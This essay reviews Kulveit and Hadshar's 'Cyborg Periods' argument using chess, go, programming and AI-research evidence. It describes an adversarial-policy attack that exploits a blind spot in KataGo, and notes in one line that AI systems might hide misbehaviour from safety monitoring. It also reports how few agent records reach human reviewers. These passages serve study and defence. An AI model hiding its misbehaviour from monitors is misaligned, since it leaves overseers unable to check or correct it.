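# "Cyborg Periods": Kulveit and Hadshar's case for multiple AI transitions

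## The argument: three periods and two transitions in each domain

In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue that most questions of strategy require thinking about several AI transitions, not one. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often speak of "the AI transition", the point at which AI systems overtake humans as the most powerful actors in the world, and of "AGI timelines", forecasts of when AI will match people across most intellectual work (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Both phrases suggest one change with one date. Kulveit and Hadshar say that AI has already overtaken people at chess, has not yet done so at running an organisation, and will do so in other fields at other dates. Between the period when people are best in a field and the period when AI is, there may be one when people working with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. They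 grant that a single transition may be a fair description of human history as a whole, seen from far enough away.

Kulveit published the post on 22 February 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk. It received 116 points from readers' votes, a good score compared with Kulveit's other posts from 2023 and 2024, and nine comments. A copy posted the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum received 68 points and one comment.

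Jan Kulveit worked in physics, on phase transitions and complex systems, before turning to AI. Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces him as co-founder and principal investigator of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which is based at Charles University in Prague and studies systems made up of humans and AIs. Rose Hadshar was a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* page, is now a researcher at Forethought, where she has co-written several papers on how fast AI progress could become. According to a note at the end of the post, the ideas are mostly Kulveit's, some of them from private discussions with a few other people, and Hadshar did most of the writing. The work was part of ACS's research.

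### The three periods

A domain here is any field of activity in which one can compare human and AI performance. Kulveit and Hadshar define the periods by comparing what humans achieve alone (H), what AI achieves alone (A), and what the two achieve as a team (T). The symbol ≫ means "more powerful than".

| Period | Definition | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | H ≫ A | alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
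| Cyborg period | T ≫ H and T ≫ A | visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | A ≫ H and A ≈ T | chess, go, shogi |

In the AI period, a human teammate either adds nothing or makes the results worse. A domain that goes through all three periods has two AI transitions, one from human to cyborg and one from cyborg to AI. Across all domains, that makes dozens of transitions rather than one.

The definition of the cyborg period puts no upper limit on how far A may exceed H. An AI can surpass the best human in the world while the domain stays in its cyborg period, as long as a human–AI team still beats the AI alone. A machine's victory over a human champion therefore need not mark either transition. Chess players call a human–AI team a centaur, and people still argue about whether the human adds anything to the best chess programs.

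The boundary between the human and the cyborg period is looser. Kulveit and Hadshar allow that AIs become "a bit helpful" at some point within the human period, and it is hard to say how much help that is. For example, a pocket calculator cannot keep books by itself, so H ≫ A. But a bookkeeper with a calculator far outperforms either alone, so T ≫ H and T ≫ A. Read literally, the inequalities put bookkeeping in both periods at once. The description in the cyborg row rules this out by requiring humans and AIs to be "at least comparably powerful", with different strengths and weaknesses. That is a matter of judgement, and Kulveit and Hadshar's can be generous. They place global supply chains in a cyborg period "for decades", which presumably means counting a good deal of ordinary planning software as AI.

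Kulveit and Hadshar write that there will be transitions at different times in different domains, but say only that these may move through several stages. They allow that some domains might never enter an AI period, that a cyborg period might be very brief, and that a domain might jump straight from the human period to the AI period. To show that cyborg periods are more than a curiosity, they point out that chess and go both had one, that supply chains are in one, and that art, coding and trading "arguably" are too.

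These hedges make the stage model hard to refute, because it allows for domains that skip the cyborg period and domains that never leave it. The claim that domains transition at different times is easier to refute. It would be wrong if AI overtook people in research, persuasion and manufacturing within the same few months, and describing a single transition would then have been adequate.

Kulveit and Hadshar are also unsure how big a domain should be, and say that a finer division into sub-domains or particular capabilities might sometimes be more useful. This choice matters more than they acknowledge, because it can determine whether something counts as being in a cyborg period. Suppose that programming consists of writing functions and choosing designs, and that AI alone is best at the functions while people alone are best at the designs. Then neither part is in a cyborg period, but programming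 as a whole is, because the job needs both. Some cyborg periods may be like this, with people and AI dividing up the work rather than collaborating on each part. This does the argument little harm, since anyone who has to do the whole job still needs both.

### The domains that bring power

Entering a cyborg period raises capability in a domain by definition, since T ≫ H. It also means that machines do a larger share of the work, which Kulveit and Hadshar expect to speed up progress there. In shogi this matters to shogi players. They pick out a handful of domains where it would matter to everyone:

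- research, above all AI research and alignment research
- human coordination
- persuasion
- cultural evolution, the process by which ideas spread, compete and change
- strategic goal seeking, meaning long-term planning in open-ended roles such as leading a company

Kulveit and Hadshar also list domains that seem less central to them but could still "end up mattering a lot": cybersecurity, military strategy, nuclear command and control, coding, and some kinds of physical engineering and manufacturing, including chip design. They expect they have missed some.

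In all the domains on the list, greater capability could bring large increases in power to whoever or whatever has it. This is why the list includes domains as different as persuasion and chip design. It also lets Kulveit and Hadshar discuss power in aggregate and ask how much of the power in a given domain has passed to machines.

On cultural evolution, Kulveit and Hadshar judged in early 2023 that AI was already speeding up the spread of ideas and influencing which ones spread, but played no significant part in creating them. They compare this to plant breeding before genetics, when farmers raised yields by selecting among natural variants but could not design new ones. If AI came to generate most new ideas as well, most cultural change would happen in computers rather than brains, and different kinds of ideas would survive.

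The domains also affect one another, and people tend to see their own as the decisive one. A researcher can easily imagine how automated research would change persuasion, but less easily how automated persuasion could change research by making some lines of thought unpopular and steering attention and talent elsewhere. The same warning applies to Kulveit and Hadshar's own ranking of domains. They offer no measure of power by which coordination outranks cybersecurity, and they oddly place coding at the end of the lesser group, though much of AI research is programming. Their further claim, that the order in which domains change will matter, doesn't depend on the ranking, only on several of these domains carrying a lot of power.

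### Splitting a thousand dollars

Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in computer science theory and AI safety, made the most useful addition to the definitions in a comment under the post. He is a colleague of Kulveit's, and Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* page lists both among the contributors to its work on AI.

Gavenčiak argued that an AI can be stronger alone than with a human added. He was answering the point that more thinking should not, in principle, make a system worse, because the human can always keep quiet. He replied that this holds only in a very idealised case. Suppose the human's advice is worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time. The team gains only if it can pick out the remaining 0.1%. Someone who flags ten decisions in a thousand, including the one where the human's advice is better, has done remarkably well, but has still replaced nine good decisions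 with worse ones to improve one.

He then proposed that a better way to make the comparison is to ask how one should divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI.

- In the human period, the best split is $1,000 for humans and nothing for AI.
- In the cyborg period, the best split is somewhere in between, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed by a factor of, say, ten.
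- In the AI period, the best split is $1,000 for AI, and moving the last dollar to humans would make the result strictly worse.

A hypothetical example illustrates the test. An archive has $1,000 to transcribe a parish register and wants as many correct entries as possible. The register has 10,000 handwritten entries, 2,000 of them damaged. A palaeographer, an expert in old handwriting, charges $2 per entry.

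In the first period, the human period, the available software makes so many mistakes that finding them takes as long as transcribing from scratch. The whole budget goes to the palaeographer and buys 500 entries. Every $2 moved to software would reduce the total by one entry.

Some years later, software reads the 8,000 undamaged entries correctly at one cent each but can make nothing of the damaged ones. The archive should spend $80 on software and the remaining $920 on the palaeographer, who gets through 460 damaged entries, for a total of 8,460. Now vary the prices:

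| Price change | Best split (software / palaeographer) | Entries, best split | Entries, all human | Entries, all software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 / $920 | 8,460 | 500 | 8,000 |
| Palaeographer ten times dearer | $80 / $920 | 8,046 | 50 | 8,000 |
| Palaeographer ten times cheaper | $80 / $400, the rest unspent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Software ten times dearer | $800 / $200 | 8,100 | 500 | 8,000 |
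| Software ten times cheaper | $8 / $992 | 8,496 | 500 | 8,000 |

The mixed split wins every time, so the project is in its cyborg period.

Later still, a new program reads all 10,000 entries, including the damaged ones, more accurately than the palaeographer does. It costs ten cents an entry, which uses up the $1,000 exactly. Moving $2 from the program to the palaeographer now gains one entry and loses twenty. Paying the palaeographer to check the program's work is no better if the checks introduce more errors than they correct. Gavenčiak names both problems, lost capacity and noise from the human, and either is enough to put the project in its AI period.

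Fixing the budget mainly adds the cost of the human to the inequalities. The inequality A ≈ T doesn't specify how much each side may spend, so a team made up of an AI and a person who agrees with it will always match the AI. Under a fixed budget, that person's wages leave the team with less money for computing than the AI would have alone.

The tenfold condition also helps with the bookkeeper's calculator. Suppose that in the archive's early days, a $20 program suggesting place names lets the palaeographer work 5% faster. It is worth buying, since the remaining $980 yields about 514 entries, against 500 without the program. At ten times the price it is not, since the remaining $800 yields only 420. So this period fails the test for a cyborg period, even though the best split at the original price included both the palaeographer and software. Strictly speaking, it also fails the test for a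 human period, because some of the money went to software. This is a gap in the test as stated, since the natural reading is a human period with a handy tool.

Gavenčiak also wrote that transitions in complicated real-world domains may be less sharp than in chess, and that it would be informative to track how spending divides between humans and AI over time. He suggested starting with quantitative trading, coding assistants, and public relations and advertising agencies. The idea is attractive, but the figures would need careful reading. The periods differ in whether a share is zero, and the size of a share is a poor measure of who does the work. In the cyborg stage of the example, software accounts for 8% of the spending but produces about 95% of the entries. Accounts also record how firms actually divide their money, which may lag well behind how they should divide it.

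Gavenčiak concedes that the definition is not yet well formalised and names two difficulties. One is deciding what counts as part of a project. Even artists and philosophers make good use of some weak AI somewhere in their business. A sculptor might pay for AI that answers customers' emails, for example, but it doesn't help make the sculptures. To say that sculpture is in its human period, one has to separate the core of the work from the rest, and he admits that this separation is artificial.

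The other difficulty concerns people who supply only preferences. Someone at the archive has to decide which register to transcribe and whether to modernise the spelling. Those decisions remain valuable however good the software gets, and Gavenčiak was not sure whether a project that relies on them belongs to the cyborg or the AI period. If deciding what one wants counts as a contribution, nothing that AI does on people's behalf ever reaches an AI period. Otherwise, a domain can be in its AI period while people still choose all its goals. The question rarely arises in chess, because the rules define winning, but working out what people want is a large part of human coordination and of leading a company.

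## Chess and go: has the human contribution fallen to nothing?

Chess is the easiest to check of Kulveit and Hadshar's three examples of the AI period, because people have played it publicly with computers as partners since 1998, often for prize money.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. In 1998 he introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game but chooses the moves himself. At the first event, in León, Spain, that June, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew their match 3–3. Each player had an hour per game.

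Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, lifted most of the remaining restrictions, so players could form teams, run any software and consult anyone. The best-known series, PAL/CSS, held eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters entered the first, but the winner was ZackS, a pair of American amateurs who knew their chess software very well. People have cited the result ever since as a sign that humans will stay useful alongside machines, because knowing how to work with engines had counted for more than knowing chess.

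ZackS beat other teams, though, which leaves open how much the two amateurs added to their engines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to measure how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move and how large the player's errors were. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching moves, where equal strength would have given them about 50, but slightly less than half of the top places for small errors. Many of the engines that did best on errors had played in matches with far more thinking time than the freestyle events allowed, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams. Overall, the results suggest that the teams were a little better than engines alone.

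By 2013 even that margin was in doubt. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what a person could still do for an engine:

- cut short lines of analysis that lead nowhere
- find positions where two engines disagree and make them look deeper
- decide how long to spend on each move
- set traps in openings that an opposing program is known to play

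As engines improve, people can contribute less in most of these ways. Engines still disagree, but a person has to search further to find the disagreements and has less idea which engine to trust. This work also takes time. Cowen reported that the best teams were still ahead of engines in ninety-minute games around 2008, but that some enthusiasts thought this was no longer true when he wrote. People still helped when they had a day for each move, but had been no help for some time in games lasting a minute or less.

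Four years later an engine, Zor, won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best human–AI team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but the result fits Cowen's account. At ordinary tournament speeds, then, the cyborg period in chess probably ended between 2008 and 2017, at least ten years after Kasparov's defeat.

### The dispute in the comments

One reader of *Cyborg Periods* asked why it listed chess as an example of the AI period. The reader had found a Stack Exchange answer suggesting that teams still beat engines, but was struggling to find good evidence either way. The discussion then turned to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines.

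Another reader, Lone Pine, argued that a team can't be worse than its engine, because the human can always play the engine's move. Kulveit replied that the Stack Exchange answer was weak evidence, since its chart came from someone selling financial advice and the interview it relied on dated from 2016. He added that ratings were little help, because they are relative to the other players in a pool and engines are usually rated in tournaments where every program runs on the same hardware. He guessed that more hardware could replace whatever the human adds. If spending $1 million on computing instead of on the human worked better, he would call that the AI period for most practical purposes.

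The first reader accepted this but still asked for clear evidence, and complained that people state the conclusion too confidently. The complaint has some merit. The Algorithmic Bridge, for example, quotes a scheme in which AI passes from "superhuman" to "ultrahuman" once no human can improve its results, and asserts that this has happened in chess.

Lone Pine's argument holds only if the human always copies the engine, and a team that does this is already in the AI period. For chess to still be in its cyborg period, the human must sometimes overrule the engine, and then faces the problem Gavenčiak raised of telling the engine's rare mistakes from its good moves.

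### A world championship of draws

The best testimony that humans still contribute comes from Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship (2020–2022). Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, maintains that the leading players do not let their computers choose the moves. He ran two servers able to examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and says this was nowhere near enough.

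Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that seems to lose a knight a few moves later. Engines kept rating it as bad for days. But just after the knight is trapped, White can sacrifice a bishop and win by force. When Edwards entered the moves up to the sacrifice and had the engine search from there, it rated White as winning. He knew to look for that kind of sacrifice because he had written a book about it.

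This is a real human contribution, and it counts against Kulveit's reply as it applies to 2017. If an engine has set a line aside for days, doubling its hardware may just let it set the line aside faster. Better software had a larger effect. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards is much gloomier. He dates his discoveries to the time before neural-network engines and writes that those engines changed everything. He sees slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns as the main hope left for humans.

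He tried it in the final, against Sergey Osipov. He had a four-step plan to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board, and after 37 moves the pawn had advanced as far as he needed for now. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Osipov could have claimed a draw after fifty. So he switched to another plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

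Decisive games have almost vanished at this level. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s by three points, with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break, with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. One player lost most of the decisive games in that final, according to a Chess.com tally, *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Gian-Maria Tani, who runs the International Correspondence Chess Federation's title tournaments, gives the figures for the next two finals in two reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani 2025, 2026).

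| World final | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all because one player died |
| 34th (from December 2024) | 54% by August 2026 | all | none |

Ten people share the title of 33rd world correspondence chess champion. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

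We would expect these numbers if everyone were just passing on an engine's moves, but also if every finalist added something useful and all of them played almost without error. The numbers therefore don't prove that the humans no longer matter. Experts have thought since the nineteenth century that chess is a draw with best play. If so, a player who is already close to perfect has very little left to gain from a good teammate.

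A made-up example shows how hard it can be to detect a human contribution from results. Suppose that an engine alone makes a losing mistake in 1% of its games, that a human teammate cuts this to 0.5%, and that the opponent always exploits these mistakes. Although the human has halved the rate of losing mistakes, the team would win only 1% of its games against the engine, lose 0.5% and draw the rest. Distinguishing this result from luck with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take about 2,400 games, the equivalent of nearly eighteen world finals, each lasting two years or more.

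A more basic problem is that no engine plays alone in the finals, so they compare teams only with other teams. Edwards dares anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence players to prove it. That would be the right experiment, though preferably on more powerful hardware.

Kulveit's point about hardware is just as hard to test on these results. Edwards believes computing power matters a great deal, and blames Russian players' poor showing in the correspondence olympiad on sanctions that cut them off from it. But three of the ten players who share the 33rd world title are Russian. The cost-allocation test, which is about how best to split a fixed budget between human and AI work, doesn't settle the question either, because there is no sign that spending a little more on one or the other would have changed any result in the 33rd final.

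One way to test whether people still contribute, despite the frequent draws, is to make small advantages count. Nickel helped to organise a tournament of 13 players, which began in November 2025, to try a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. It gives unequal points for a draw when one side finishes with more material. If some players regularly came out ahead under such a system, despite similar engines and hardware, it would suggest that the person still makes a difference. Another way is to start from lopsided positions, which The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains is already done in championships between engines to avoid constant draws. A match from such positions between teams and engines on equal budgets would be far better evidence of whether people still contribute than another drawn world final.

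Lone Pine had instead suggested that chess would enter its AI period when correspondence chess became so dull that players gave it up. That has not happened. Tani could find only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final instead of the usual 17, and he has put off the 35th until 2027, but entries for the preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. In any case, this measures whether people enjoy the game, which they could do even if they added nothing to the engines' play.

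Kulveit and Hadshar's label therefore seems right for chess at tournament speeds. For correspondence chess it is a reasonable guess, since the human contribution is now too small to see in the results. That is close to what A ≈ T means in practice, though nobody has shown that the contribution is zero.

### A human victory over a superhuman go program

Go looks like a simpler case. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Only a few years earlier, go programs had been no match for professionals, so go's cyborg period must have been short. It left no record comparable to that of the freestyle chess tournaments.

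In February 2023, the month Kulveit published the post, news came out that an amateur had repeatedly beaten a top go program. His wins relied on a discovery reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and let the attacker consult KataGo's network during training and play, so that it could predict KataGo's replies and look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

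The attacker plays go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo with a trick. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same attack. He won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. According to a thread on the forum TalkChess, *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines*, he told the *Financial Times* that the program failed to respond to the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete, something a human would easily have seen.

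The weakness has proved hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions showing the trick | 91% |
| Training it against attackers over repeated rounds | 81% |
| Building a go program on a different type of neural network | 78% |

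The defences did help against already known attacks. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

This doesn't put go back in its human period, because Pelrine needed a program to find the trick and KataGo remains far stronger than he is in ordinary play. But A ≫ H describes average strength against opponents who are trying to play good go, which doesn't predict the result against someone looking for a flaw in the program.

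It also affects how much a human teammate can add. A person could play KataGo's moves except when a ring of its stones is about to be surrounded. This person would add nothing against normal opponents but might save most of the games against Pelrine. So go can be in its AI period or its cyborg period depending on the opponent. Chess engines face opponents who play to win at chess, so the correspondence results don't measure this sort of failure. In domains such as cybersecurity or military strategy, where opponents have every reason to look for such failures, I would be slower to conclude from a good average that the human is no longer needed.

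### Teams outside games

Outside games, researchers have often compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task, an experiment that correspondence chess lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 measured effects from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

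The average combines gains and losses. Adding AI improved on the humans' performance by 0.46 standard deviations where the humans were stronger alone, but adding humans reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 where the AI was stronger alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

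The people judging hotel reviews could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers, but they did not. Lone Pine's reassurance fails in practice because people overrule the AI when it is right and cannot reliably tell when to accept its answers.

This also makes the long cyborg period in chess look unusual. Freestyle teams kept beating engines for years after engines had overtaken the best humans, whereas in these experiments the benefit tended to disappear once the AI was ahead. This may be because freestyle players had practised with their engines for years and competed for money, while participants in an experiment often meet the AI for the first time that day. The experiments also used older AI systems, and few involved chatbots.

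Two studies from 2025 did use chatbots, both in medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked, partly because they left out important details when describing the problem.

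The human-AI team did far worse than the AI alone, but the comparison is slightly odd because the researchers had written out the symptoms for the AI. A real patient has to describe their own symptoms, so the team can't do without the patient, even though the patient is its main source of error.

Trained users did much better in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. The others gave their own assessment and received one from an AI, which then compared the two and commented on where they differed. These clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its assessment first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the teams was too small to be statistically reliable. This better way of working together removed most of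 the harm, but the clinicians still added nothing measurable to the AI's performance.

Both studies concern judgement tasks, which have a right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for teams that created something, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of their effects came from such tasks and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tong (2026) describes the same divide in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on human–AI collaboration, and adds defining the problem to the tasks where teams do well. Tong also attributes some of the failures to people losing skills as they come to rely on AI. If that is right, a domain could reach its AI period sooner than AI progress alone would suggest, because the people on the team would be getting worse at the task.

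## Programming and AI research: a cyborg period under way

In early 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar wrote that programming was "arguably" in its cyborg period and that alignment research was in its human period. If they were right about programming, people working with AI should have done better than people working without it. A careful test two years later found that people working with AI did worse.

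### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on nearly all of them. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

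Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Having the option to use AI hurt the programmers, apparently because they misjudged when it would help. By Lone Pine's reasoning about chess, the option should never have hurt them, since they were free to leave the AI off whenever they expected no help from it.

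So T ≫ H was false for these people on these projects. The post could still be right about programming as a whole. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI gave a 56% speedup on a small, self-contained job, writing a basic web server. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants already knew them well. Writing small new programs may have been in its cyborg period in 2025 while expert work on large old ones was still in its human period. The trial also gave no tasks to AI alone, so it didn't test whether T ≫ A.

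In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) tried again with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

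Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR believes the real gain is larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, because it might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

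Withholding tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR calls the data very weak evidence about how much the benefit has grown.

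### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published much larger numbers about its own staff. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products, and that each engineer produced about eight times as much code as a few years earlier.

We can't tell from either figure which period programming is in. Suppose that engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review Claude's work. If their direction and review make the software better, programming there is in its cyborg period, even if Claude writes every line. If Claude would do as well without them, programming there is in its AI period. Claude's share of the code could be the same in both cases.

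It is also unclear how much the extra code has increased research output. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, but that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

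Suppose, as in one reply to Kwa's note, that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could only double their research, which would need only twice as much code. So if researchers produce eight times as much code, either much of it is wasted or they have found ways to use code in place of other work.

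If they have, the gain can be larger. Take a simple formula of the kind economists use, R = √(C × W), where R is research, C is code and W is all other work. If W stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. That assumes the new code is as useful as the old, and some of it probably isn't. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can write longer code that does the same job. Someone else replied to Kwa that their team now tests more product ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before.

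METR (2026) tried to get round this by surveying 349 technical workers on how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time they saved. These can differ because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand. The time saved is large, but the dashboard may be worth little if the researcher would otherwise have managed without one.

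### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the result on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assisting, collaborating and leading to full autonomy. At the leading level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people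 only supervise.

More than 90% of the work reached at least the "collaborating" grade, and none reached full autonomy. Claude collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds of the work. This looks like a cyborg period, but Claude did the grading and may over- or underrate AI's role. The scale also measures who does the work, not how much worse the result would be without people, whose supervision might catch a disastrous mistake or add nothing.

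Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how little of agents' work people check. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of this work each week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human. Engineers may also review the same work elsewhere, for example when they approve code.

Outside evidence came two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

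The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

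METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the twofold figure is right, Anthropic now makes two years' progress in a year, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

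These results bear on both halves of the definition and are better evidence for a cyborg period than any count of lines of code. The acceleration suggests that researchers with today's AI outperform researchers with the AI of 2024 and 2025, and presumably researchers with none, so T ≫ H. The speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, which supports T ≫ A. According to a summary by Globaia, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life".

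Alignment research is harder to place because Anthropic's 26% is not specific to it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that nobody knows whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as others. They suspect that safety is harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Still, much alignment research is writing code and running experiments, which have probably left the human period along with the rest of programming. Deciding which experiments would show that a model is safe may still be in the human period. If so, that difference would matter for whether alignment research keeps up with AI research.

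### What spending can and cannot show

Gavenčiak's cost-allocation test requires spending figures. Chan and colleagues propose tracking one such figure, the share of a company's AI research spending that goes to computing. They would expect this share to rise as AI takes over the work.

Computing's share of spending is a poor measure of how much research AI does, because most AI companies would spend heavily on computing even if people did all the research. For example, a laboratory might spend $100 million on researchers, $850 million on training models and $50 million on running AI agents that help the researchers. Computing takes 90% of this budget, but the researchers still cost twice as much as the agents. If the laboratory doubles its spending on training, the computing share rises to about 95% without any change in who does the research.

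The test would need the $50 million figure. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how companies divide their computing among activities, including internal use of their own models, and that data would be a close substitute. Anthropic has published a breakdown of its computing for one week in July 2026, but it is split between AI development and safety research, so it can't be used for this test.

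The public evidence rules out only the extremes of all-human and all-AI work, and only roughly. Companies still pay engineers, so they evidently think the best mix includes some human work. Some programmers turned down METR's $50 an hour for work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI, so they evidently think the best mix includes some AI. Nobody has shown that the best mix would still include both after a tenfold change in price, as Gavenčiak's definition of the cyborg period requires.

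Chan and colleagues recommend giving the same AI research tasks to people alone, human–AI teams and AI alone. This would provide stronger evidence than accounts can, because it would measure H, T and A directly. The researchers expect some reluctance to share the results, since a large lead for teams could undermine the marketing of AI agents, and a large lead for AI alone could make the public worry about jobs or about losing control of AI.

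### When a program can check the work

In mathematics, by contrast, a program can do much of the reviewing. Once a human or an AI has written every step of a proof in a formal language, a computer can check it.

If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it line by line. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof makes no unwarranted assumptions, so a small human contribution can achieve a lot. AI research has no such checker. An experiment can run without errors and still be the wrong experiment, and a higher benchmark score may not mean a more useful model. If the need for this kind of human judgement keeps AI research in its cyborg period, better automatic checking of results could end the period, just as better models could.

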